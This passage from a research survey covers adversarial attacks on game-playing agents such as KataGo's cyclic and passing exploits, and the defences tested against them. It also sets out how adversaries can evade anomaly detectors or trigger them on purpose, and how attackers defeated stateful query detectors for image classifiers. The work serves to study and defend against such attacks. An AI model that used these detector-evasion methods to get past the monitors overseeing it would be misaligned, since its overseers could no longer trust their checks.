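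Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.13% of KataGo's own training compute. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary claims one corner and places weak stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too and scores its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the area it never secured.

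KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues turned off the optional settings that make it pass early in games with humans, so this is not a misunderstanding about which rules apply.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move in every game, it put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. An alarm triggered by a drop in its predicted chance of winning would not have gone off in any of these games.

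KataGo needed only a little search to beat this adversary in most games. The adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. Accurately simulating KataGo's search raised the adversary's win rate to 88%, but this version won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits.

### A rule against early passing

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule. After KataGo finishes its search, the rule removes passing from its options unless the only legal moves left are inside territory that KataGo would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The rule also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, since filling it in could eventually lose the territory.

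The rule applies in every game, so it needs no detector and has no detection delay. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the guarded program. Against the unguarded program, the guarded one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. The rule probably weakens the program slightly, since equal players would rarely produce two results so far below 500, though Wang and colleagues describe the two programs as about equally strong. This effect is far smaller than the effect of masking on the runner.

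The rule also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, each player has stones that the other could capture, but whoever moves there first loses their own, so both players should leave the area alone. In one example, KataGo was ahead by 8.5 points and only needed to pass. The unguarded program passed and won. The rule stopped the guarded program from passing, so it moved in the seki, lost its stones there and fell 25.5 points behind.

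Guarding the program removed one exploit from the combined policy but added another. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network. It consistently set up seki positions to beat the guarded program, but lost to the unguarded one.

### The cyclic exploit

In the main repeat of the attack, the adversary started from random weights. It trained against a series of increasingly strong guarded KataGo networks, then against the strongest one with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary learned a completely different exploit.

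The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a closed loop. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside, then fills the last empty points beside it and captures the whole loop. Even an amateur could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network passes information around the loop without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points more than once and overestimate the loop's safety.

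This adversary won all 1,048 games against the guarded program when the program played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the unguarded program without search too, so the passing rule did not cause the weakness. The first attack probably missed this weakness because the passing exploit was easier to find.

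The passing rule may have increased the compute needed to train an attack. Tseng and colleagues report that the second training run had used 164 GPU-days when it first produced an adversary able to beat KataGo playing without search. That is about eight times the compute used for the passing adversary, although the two runs also used different training schedules. The full run took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate. Much of this went to games against opponents that searched deeply.

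The finished adversary was still a poor Go player. On a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at the level of a novice.

### More search as a fallback

A Go program could respond to an alarm by searching more deeply. This is an attractive fallback because a false alarm only slows the program down. Unlike a mask, deeper search makes the program stronger against normal opponents.

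Against the cyclic adversary, though, more search helps only a little for the computation it takes. The adversary won 97.3% of games against unguarded KataGo at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Searching about 2,400 times as much raised KataGo's win rate from about 3% to 28%, but at ten million visits a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

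Deeper search helps so little partly because the network guides it. At each position on KataGo's turn, the search explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average forecast over the positions already examined after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of visits made from the current position, n(c) is the number of those visits that explored c, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same formula from the opponent's side.

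If the network assigns the moves the same value, each move c gets a share of the visits roughly equal to p(c), the probability the network gives it. If a trap takes six moves to play out and the network gives each a 10% probability, only about one visit in a million follows the sequence to the end. For an eight-move trap, the share is about one in 100 million, so a search of ten million visits will probably miss it.

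Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search on ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each marking its last chance to win. KataGo found a winning move in two of the positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. The adversary in those games was an earlier version trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits.

The final adversary set deeper traps. In 25 sampled wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in wins by the earlier version. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

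Partway through the second training run, the adversary was capturing large groups that had few empty points beside them. This worked against play without search, but almost never against search with 4,096 visits. Search is therefore a reasonable fallback against exploits that depend on shallow mistakes. But an attacker who expects deep search can train against it, and the fallback still relies on the network that misjudges loops.

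### Why KataGo's forecast is a late alarm

A program that searches more deeply only after an alarm also has to raise the alarm before the game is lost. KataGo's own forecast often stays high until one move before the capture, but the last chance to win comes about six to eight moves before the capture. An alarm based on the forecast would therefore typically sound several moves too late, and the fallback could save almost none of the detected games.

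In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo's predicted chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. KataGo could have saved its loop of stones with simple moves until the adversary played move 189, after which the loop could not escape. The game continued for another 109 moves.

In some other games, the forecast swung wildly before settling on a loss. A detector for sudden swings might give an earlier warning in these games, but ordinary fights in which the lead really changes hands would also trigger it.

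The adversary's network gave more reliable forecasts. In the 250 games with the passing exploit, it predicted a win rate of 98.6% just before the end, and the true rate was 98.8%. A defender could train a second network on games like these and raise an alarm when its forecast differed greatly from KataGo's. Wang and colleagues did not test such a detector, and it might detect only the exploits in its training data.

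The opponent's behaviour could give an earlier signal. The cyclic adversary plays strange, weak moves from the opening, so in the analysed game a detector would have had more than 180 moves in which to flag it. But a strong player can use the same exploit while making ordinary moves elsewhere on the board, which leaves a detector less evidence. A Go expert on the research team learned the exploit from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

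### Retrained and redesigned programs

The three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested change either the network's weights or its design, and do not detect an opponent or switch policy during play. The results are still useful evidence about whether a defence that works against a known adversary also works against a new one.

In December 2022, Wu introduced the first defence by starting some of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with loops. The original cyclic adversary eventually stopped winning, but fine-tuning raised its win rate against the December 2023 network from 0% to 92%. The fine-tuning used only 8% as much compute as the defence. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May 2024 network.

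For the second defence, they alternated nine rounds of training between KataGo and its adversary. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board largely through small neighbourhoods, and some researchers had suspected that this caused the problem with loops.

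The table shows how often adversaries won before and after training against each defence. The visits are those of the defended program.

| Defence | Earlier adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
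| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the new adversaries in the table used variations of the cyclic exploit. The differences are minor to a human. For example, one adversary typically forms a larger, oblong loop, while another leaves only a tiny group inside the loop. But a network that had learned to handle one variation could still lose to another.

Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that does not use a loop. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. A rule against repeating a board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing, and one of the adversary's doomed groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the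 May 2024 network.

The nine rounds of retraining gave some protection. A separate adversary, trained with about 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining also weakened the program in normal play, where the original KataGo network won 66% of games against the retrained one with 4,096 visits each. The passing rule weakened normal play much less, but it protected against only one exploit.

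The newest network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them. No later published test seems to show whether the cyclic exploit still works against current versions.

### Guards built into KataGo

KataGo has one documented guard against an unusual style of play, mirror Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the board. KataGo's configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, describes "experimental logic" to counter mirror Go. This logic is on by default when KataGo plays and off when it analyses a game.

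In the forum thread *Mirror Go as white*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, says the logic usually nudges the program's play very gently. It pushes harder in more difficult cases, such as when Black mirrors and also receives the bonus points that normally go to White. The logic is off during analysis because it distorts the reported win rates. This setup resembles the signal, detector and response of the robot defences, but it adjusts KataGo's normal play instead of replacing it.

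There are no published win rates for KataGo with and without its mirror logic. Wang and colleagues tried a simple program that mirrored KataGo's moves, but it had little success once KataGo used at least 4 visits. Those games do not isolate the logic's effect, because KataGo can also break the symmetry by chance with an ordinary good move.

Other settings in *gtp_example.cfg* address known problems without checking how the opponent behaves. One stops KataGo from assuming that its pass will end the game. Another, off by default, avoids an opening sequence that some networks misjudge. According to KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training*, a third corrects a fault in which the search tries an unlikely pass and the opponent's pass in reply keeps it from reaching the right evaluation. Tseng and colleagues used the mirror logic and both passing settings in their evaluation games. The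 cyclic attacks still worked, which is unsurprising because none of these settings addresses loops.

A hand-written guard could search the board for loops, or monitor the layer-26 activations that respond to them, and then check whether the program should capture the group inside. Hand-written algorithms already give KataGo other information, including the number of empty points beside each group. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested such a guard. It might stop several versions of the cyclic exploit without retraining, but it would miss the gift attack, which needs no loop.

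## Can an adversary evade the detector or turn it against the agent?

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to beat the victim with play that the detector accepts as normal. A competent opponent can also trigger the detector deliberately, then play normally against the weaker fallback policy. Making the detector more sensitive makes evasion harder but deliberate triggering easier.

### Winning while looking normal

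Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for winning, so those adversaries had no reason to look normal. An evasive adversary would instead maximise

P(win) − λ · P(alarm),

where λ sets how many wins it will give up to avoid an alarm. Caulfield Curley and colleagues, who propose this kind of training as future work, expect it to produce something like feinting in sport instead of contortions on the ground.

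An adversary that trains against the whole combined policy doesn't strictly need a separate penalty for triggering the detector. If the fallback is harder to beat, an alarm already lowers its chance of winning. But the penalty gives it more direct feedback about what the detector reacts to.

The likelihood-ratio detector from the rock-paper-scissors example can fail badly. It models an abnormal opponent as one who plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Such an opponent wins about 0.06 points a round from the rock-lover and triggers the alarm after about 80 rounds.

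An adaptive opponent could evade the detector by playing only paper and rock, choosing rock whenever another paper would set off the alarm. Since each paper adds 0.405 to the detector's total and each rock subtracts 0.288, the opponent can play paper in 41.5% of rounds indefinitely. Each paper earns 0.25 points on average and each rock earns nothing, so the opponent averages about 0.10 points a round, or more than 100 points in 1,000 rounds. It earns more per round than the opponent the detector catches.

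To make a profit in this game, an opponent has to play paper more often than scissors, which a normal opponent doesn't do. The adaptive opponent is therefore abnormal, but the detector treats rock and scissors as equivalent, so it doesn't detect that the opponent no longer plays scissors. If the detector's candidates also included this opponent's policy, it would flag the opponent after about 13 rounds.

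### Does winning require abnormal behaviour?

In the robot games, evasion depends on whether the adversary's strange behaviour is necessary to the exploit or only incidental. The case that an adversary can do without it has four premises:

1. Known adversaries look strange partly because nothing in their training discouraged it.
2. The victim has many weaknesses, and ordinary-looking play can exploit some of them.
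3. The detector will miss some of this play, because it has to accept many normal styles.
4. An attacker that can practise against the combined policy will find play of this kind.

The second premise matters most and has some support. Zheng and colleagues' blocker won 84% of its games by moving to intercept the runner. A human expert beat KataGo with the cyclic exploit while playing ordinary moves elsewhere on the board.

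The opposite case also has four premises:

1. The victim trained against normal opponents for hundreds of millions of timesteps, so it plays well in the situations they create.
2. An opponent that wins much more often must therefore lead the victim into other situations.
3. Those situations leave a trace in the victim's observations or activations.
4. The detector can recognise the trace before the game is lost.

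The first of these premises is doubtful because self-play did not bring the victims to equilibrium, and they may have weaknesses even in familiar situations. The fourth is false if a brief abnormal movement is enough to make the victim fall.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2021) treat this question mathematically in *Identity Concealment Games*. Their hostile player has to win while its games look like those of an average, harmless player. They measure how much it reveals by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two players' distributions of whole games. The divergence is infinite if the hostile player ever takes an action that the average player never takes. Such an action identifies the hostile player with certainty, so an exploit that depends on it can't be hidden.

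Otherwise, a simple lower bound applies because the result of a game is part of its record. If the adversary wins a share w of its games and a normal opponent wins a share p, the evidence D that a whole game provides on average satisfies

D ≥ w · log(w / p) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w) / (1 − p)).

For the blockers in You Shall Not Pass, w is 0.86 and p is 0.47, so D is at least 0.33. With a threshold of 4.6, a likelihood-ratio detector might therefore need 14 to 16 games to detect a perfectly disguised adversary, one whose wins look exactly like a normal blocker's wins and whose losses look like a normal blocker's losses. Only the results of the games would distinguish such an adversary from a normal blocker, so the detector could not raise a useful alarm during a game. Nobody knows whether the game's physics and the runner's particular weaknesses allow a disguise that good.

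Karabag and colleagues also prove that a hostile player can hide at least as well against an imperfect opponent as against a perfect one. It can learn how from recordings of average players' games, without giving itself away by experimenting. Their results are purely theoretical and assume that both players see the full state of the game and each other's actions.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have trained an adversary against an agent that detects abnormal opponents and switches to a fallback in a competitive game. The experiment the Galway researchers proposed in 2023 seems never to have been done. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested its 2025 attack against several defences, but none was a detector of opponents' behaviour. In its tests, one victim hardened by the retraining method PATROL won 82% of games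 under the original attack but only 38% after the attackers retrained.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the missing experiment. The victim models its opponent, but the opponent reasons one level deeper and manipulates the victim's beliefs. The victim can't work out what the opponent is doing, but it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't match its expectations. It then stops relying on its model and switches to a defensive policy.

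Alon and colleagues tested their alarm and fallback in two small repeated games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the second game, which is zero-sum, only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. The defence reduced exploitation in both games. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent that reasons more deeply can try to manipulate the alarm and fallback too, but argue that it still has less freedom to exploit the victim.

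These opponents plan with an explicit model of the victim, whereas the robot adversaries learn by trial and error over millions of timesteps. The fallback also works partly as a threat in the ultimatum game, because refusing an offer costs the deceiver money, but a runner in a zero-sum game has no similar threat.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks in competitive games, but without a detector. At every step, the attacker follows an adversarial policy with probability ε, called the attack budget, and a normal policy otherwise. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 changed the distribution of states that the victim observed much less than an unrestricted attacker that won equally often. This is the best evidence that some of the strange behavior of robot adversaries isn't needed to win.

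Liu and colleagues also prove that a small budget ε limits both the harm to the victim and the change in the states. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the victim's expected total reward changes by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, but the bound for a budget of 0.2 is 4,000. The bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, so the argument depends on the measured results.

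A small budget also doesn't guarantee that a detector would miss the attack. With ε = 0.01, the attacker takes at least one adversarial step in 95% of games that last 300 steps. If normal opponents never take that kind of step, a detector could recognise the attacker from a single one.

The paper's defence is to retrain the victim against attackers with a given budget. The attacker learns much faster than the victim, so the victim always faces something close to its worst-case opponent. In RoboSumo, newly trained attackers did worse against these victims than against victims trained by ordinary self-play. However, this defence changes the victim's weights.

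Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, trained cheating players to win while avoiding a detector. The cheaters can see hidden information, such as the whole map in a grid game or the order of the deck in blackjack. A classifier estimates the probability D that a finished game was played by a cheater, and the cheater's reward is its winnings plus λ · log(1 − D). Since D is between 0 and 1, the added term is a penalty that grows as D rises.

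The cheater learns when to use its hidden information and when to play like an honest player. With λ at 1 or above, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, close to chance. At an AUROC of 0.6, the cheater kept 30% to 40% of an undisguised cheater's advantage over an honest player. In the grid game, the cheater took longer routes to items, and in blackjack it doubled its bets less often.

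This weak signal adds up over repeated games. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, combining about 42 games would raise the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.95. Park and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across games. However, their cheaters had no opponent to confuse, and the detector produced its result only after the game, so there was no fallback to switch to.

In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) trained agents to be hard to predict. After each game, they fitted a small decision tree to some of the agent's actions. The more accurately the tree predicted other actions from that game, the more they lowered the agent's reward. In one test, a minnow had to swim past a shark. An ordinary minnow took a fairly direct route, while one trained with equal weights on success and unpredictability approached the shark,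 swerved and slipped past.

Moderate weights on unpredictability gave the best balance between succeeding and being hard to predict, while higher weights made the agents erratic. Adding noise to an ordinary minnow did not make it as hard to predict, so randomness alone does not explain the effect.

This would help an adversary against a defender who tries to forecast its next move. But a detector that compares an opponent with a model of normal play might flag a SAD-RL agent sooner because its actions are surprising. The decision trees were also deliberately simple, and the agents' opponents followed fixed rules.

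The earlier experiments on compromised teammates are the most relevant here. In the games with continuous actions, attackers trained to evade the detector still did most of the damage, but they remained fairly easy to catch. This suggests that the damage partly depended on abnormal behaviour, although a team's designers know much more precisely what counts as normal for a teammate than for an opponent.

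### Lessons from adversarial images

Researchers have tested adaptive attacks much more thoroughly on image classifiers. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the detection methods they examined.

One of the ten was a second neural network trained to separate normal images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra category for "adversarial", and searched for images that it would put in the wrong ordinary category. The search succeeded every time, and the average size of the changes rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 on their distance measure.

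The merged function plays the same role as the combined policy in a game, since the attacker treats the whole defence as a single target. Of the ten methods, five gave no extra protection against a tailored attack, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Evading a detector is probably harder in a game than it is with images. Carlini and Wagner could change any pixel in an image and calculate exactly how each change would affect the network. A robot adversary can only move its own body, may see only the results, and has to stay below the detection threshold for a whole game.

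Their advice on testing does apply here. They found that the most obvious formula for the attacker's goal often made a defence look much stronger than it was. A single failed attempt to train an evasive robot adversary could mislead a defender in the same way.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why claims of reliable detection deserve suspicion. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of an original. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2:

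1. Run the detector, and use its label if it accepts the image.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds something because the original image is within range. Each of the two steps covers at most ε/2, so whatever the search finds is at most ε from the original, and the detector must have labelled it correctly.

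For a neural network, this search would take too much computation to be practical, so the result serves as a test of whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against changes for which the best classifier had 30% accuracy. Tramèr thinks the claims were implausibly high mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

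Given the computational caveat, a practical detector could in principle exist where a practical classifier doesn't. Tramèr gives reasons to doubt that extra computation would help much, but no proof. The argument also needs a true measure of distance, which some kinds of attack lack.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to games, because it counts every rejected attack as a success for the defender, while a game-playing agent still has to beat its opponent after the alarm. But a simpler version of the argument works for games and needs no search. If no adversary could beat the combined policy, it would be hard to exploit, and hundreds of millions of timesteps of self-play failed to produce such a policy. It is possible that the combined policy is this robust, since remembering the opponent's earlier behaviour may help, but claiming so would require evidence as strong as a claim to have trained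 a robust policy directly.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Deliberate triggering appears to be untested, so the case for it is inferred from the masking results. In You Shall Not Pass, masking the runner raises a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. If a blocker could trigger the mask at the very start without playing worse, the best known attack on the combined policy would win 78% of games, only 8 percentage points less than the adversary wins against an undefended runner.

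The true gain could be larger, because the blocker that won 78% had not trained against a masked runner. A blocker trained to trigger the mask could then move somewhere the runner was likely to go, since the masked runner acts as if the blocker were still in its starting position.

On the other hand, the blocker has to spend time behaving strangely. If a share s of the benefit remains when the alarm sounds, and the strange behaviour costs c percentage points, triggering pays when

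31s > c.

The Galway detector usually recognised adversaries about a third of the way through a game. If two-thirds of the benefit remained at that point, an opponent would gain from triggering the detector as long as it lost less than about 21 points by doing so. A blocker that lay on the floor until the alarm would probably lose more than that, since the runner beats a limp opponent almost every time. But an opponent may be able to look abnormal and play well at the same time. The Galway classifier relied partly on a shoulder rotation, while normal goalkeepers mostly use their legs. A goalkeeper might therefore be able to swing its arms oddly while keeping its legs ready to block the ball.

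This attack is more attractive against Caulfield Curley and colleagues' system because the mask stays on for the rest of the game. A goalkeeper that triggers the mask once can then play normally against a kicker that can't see where the goalkeeper is.

Even a few such opponents would change when the defence is worth using. If one normal blocker in ten learned to trigger the alarm without any disadvantage to itself, the share of adversaries at which the instant detector breaks even would rise from the earlier estimate of 0.8% to about 4.6%.

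Opponents can profit from similar tricks against agents that learn from past play. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a poker player who starts very conservatively, waits for the agent to adapt, then becomes aggressive. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of such play as a "deception bonus", the extra payoff from the best deceptive sequence of moves over the best fixed and publicly known mixed strategy.

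The victims in their main examples always choose the action that would have done best against the opponent's past moves. In one game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the best fixed mixture of moves earns nothing against such a victim, while an opponent who alternates between two moves earns half a point a round. Finding the best deceptive sequence can be computationally intractable, even in zero-sum games, but a very simple sequence can still exploit the victim.

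Ahmadi and colleagues also give a game with no deception bonus. One of the victim's actions is best whatever the opponent does, so the opponent can't change the victim's behaviour. Their victims have no alarm, so the results illustrate the incentive but don't show how well triggering an alarm would work.

Deception can also backfire. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) trained agents to reach a goal while hiding it from a pirate that tried to intercept them. In a grid version of the game, the pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5% of runs, the best deceptive agent in 54.0%, and another deceptive agent in 79.5%. Some misleading moves made the pirate less sure of the goal without changing its course, so they only lengthened the agent's route. Similarly, a blocker that behaves strangely but stays just below the alarm threshold would only waste time.

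### Making both attacks harder

A defender could choose the alarm threshold at random before each game so that an adversary can't stay just below it. This would help if the exploit needs a burst of abnormal behaviour. Suppose the adversary needs 30 abnormal timesteps to bring the runner down. A detector that always waits for 50 would never stop the attack, but one that waits for a random number between 10 and 50 would stop it about half the time. The shorter waits would also cause more false alarms.

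Random thresholds would do little against an opponent that can gain an advantage without building up evidence. The paper-and-rock player could keep its total close to zero and still play paper in 41.5% of rounds. An adversary in training can also learn from its average results over many random thresholds. Tramèr notes that random defences are notoriously hard to evaluate, and leaves open whether they can make a model more robust.

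Using several detectors, such as one that checks the opponent's movements and another that checks the victim's activations, forces the adversary to look normal in several ways at once. But their false alarms add up. Three detectors with false-alarm rates of 2% each could have a combined rate of up to 6%, which would raise the break-even share of adversaries from 0.8% to 2.4% if the detection rate stayed at 90%. More detectors also give an opponent more ways to trigger the fallback.

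Updating the detector seems more promising. In the cheating experiments, cheaters earned less at the same level of detectability when the detector kept learning. With fixed detectors, it made little difference whether they examined the whole game, its length or only the reward. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) uses similar training for simulated influence campaigns. Each side also trains against older versions of the other, so that it doesn't forget how to handle strategies the other has stopped using. The training penalizes the detector for delaying its verdict. A game developer could train a detector this way without changing the victim, but would have to keep finding new adversaries to train it against.

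An opponent would gain less from triggering an alarm that expires. Suppose it takes 35 abnormal timesteps to set off an alarm, which then lasts for 65. To keep the agent masked, an opponent would have to behave strangely for about a third of the game. But a real adversary would get a new chance to attack each time the mask came off. Suppose an unmasked runner has a 1% chance of falling at each timestep of an attack and a masked one never falls. Over 300 timesteps, 70% of runners would survive if the first alarm masked them permanently, but only 35% would survive if the alarm expired.

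The defender would do better to remove the mask only when the opponent's behaviour returns to normal. Mridul and colleagues' method already changes the agent's response again when the opponent appears to switch policy. A masked network's activations no longer depend on the opponent's current position, so a detector based on activations would need something else to monitor. The defender could run a second, unmasked copy of the network for the detector and ignore the actions that copy proposes. An adversary could still alternate between attacking and playing normally, so the detector should raise the alarm sooner the second time.

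The defence may also help by forcing adversaries to give up strength to look normal. The adversarial blocker's win rate is 39 points higher than the normal blocker's. If it could keep only 30% to 40% of that advantage while avoiding detection, as the simulated cheaters did, it would win 59% to 63% of games instead of 86%. The detector would then reduce the damage without raising an alarm. But a blocker that could trigger the mask early and with little effort might win up to 78%, so the attacker would do better to set off the alarm than to avoid it.

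## Can the defender catch an attacker who is still learning?

An adversary has to practise before it can evade a detector. If it practises against the deployed victim, the defender will have many of its games to examine. A stateful defence keeps a record across many games, or many queries to an image classifier, and checks for signs that someone is searching for a weakness. It could raise an alarm before the attacker finds one, unlike a detector that assesses one opponent in a single game.

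### What the search looks like to the victim

Finding an exploit takes a long time. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps. Adversarial games in the Galway study lasted 296 timesteps on average, so 20 million timesteps would be about 68,000 games of that length. Training the cyclic adversary in Go took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single graphics processor.

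An attacker who trained this way against a live service should be easy to notice. It would lose nearly all its early games, play far more than any ordinary user, and change its play slightly after each batch. By keeping a record of each opponent's games, the defender can also combine weak evidence across them. Detecting the perfectly disguised blocker from the previous section would take 14 to 16 games, which is too slow to save any of those games but very early in a search of 68,000 games.

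But the defender has to know which games belong to the same attacker, and attackers can open new accounts. A detector could also mistake keen human players for attackers, because they too lose often, come back and adjust their play. No one appears to have tested a stateful detector for adversarial opponents in competitive games, so the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Attackers who practise elsewhere

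The main obstacle is that the attacker may never need to practise against the deployed victim, in which case the defender's record contains only the finished attack. Anyone can download KataGo, and Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries entirely against their own copies. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes the same problem for a face recognition system that guards a building. An intruder who tries several disguises at the door risks arrest, but one who buys the same system can test disguises at home and turn up only with one that works.

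Keeping the victim private helps less if a similar program is public. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, partly because the adversary chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do. But an attacker who needs only one win would get it after an average of about 16 games against Leela Zero or 29 against ELF OpenGo, and so few games would be hard to recognize as a search.

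Humans transferred the exploit much more successfully. The Go expert who learned it from the adversary's game records had no access to the victim's network and needed no large set of practice games. The expert beat the KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which Tseng and colleagues note is closed-source. A stateful defence would have had very little to detect in any of these cases.

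Stateful detection is therefore most useful when the victim is private and no similar program is available to practise on.

### Watching the queries to an image classifier

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) developed the idea for online image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who can't see the network's weights has to submit many slightly different versions of an image and watch how the label changes. Each version may look harmless, but ordinary users rarely submit long runs of nearly identical pictures.

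The detector stores each user's recent queries. A separate network E turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. For a new query x, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries x_1, …, x_50 and computes the average distance

d(x) = (1/50) · Σ_i ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖.

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the service closes the account and the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

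They then ran two standard attacks, both of which always succeeded eventually. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison before it can flag an attack, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could.

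Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and altered each query to make it look unrelated to the others. The best of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, or one every 138 queries. An attacker could avoid detection altogether by using random queries to push old ones out of the record. With a record of 10,000 queries, this would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500 at the prices of the time, so the defence achieved its aim of making attacks expensive for these attackers.

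The detector could do nothing about attacks prepared offline. Chen and colleagues made adversarial images on one network and showed them to another trained on the same data. The second network mislabelled up to 74% of them, compared with 8% of ordinary images. They suggest combining the detector with a network trained to resist such images. This cut the 74% to 14%, but nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary images.

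### What later attacks did

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, attacked four stateful defences, including Chen and colleagues' detector. That detector keeps a separate record for each account, so the attackers moved to a new account after each ban. Six existing attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and needed 2 to 21 accounts on average. The two attacks that Chen and colleagues had run triggered 288 and 6,377 detections in the original tests but needed only 14 and 18 accounts here. Part of the drop may be because the attackers' tasks were easier than in the original tests. One attack could settle for any wrong label, and the other could see the classifier's confidence scores.

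A defence called Blacklight compares each query with those of all users and rejects it if it is too similar to an earlier one, so extra accounts don't help an attacker. It stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried. But an attacker can use each rejection to learn more about which queries count as too similar. On each of three image datasets, the most successful of the attacks that adjusted to this information worked in 99% or 100% of cases. The extra queries would cost an attacker between $1 and $18.

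A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

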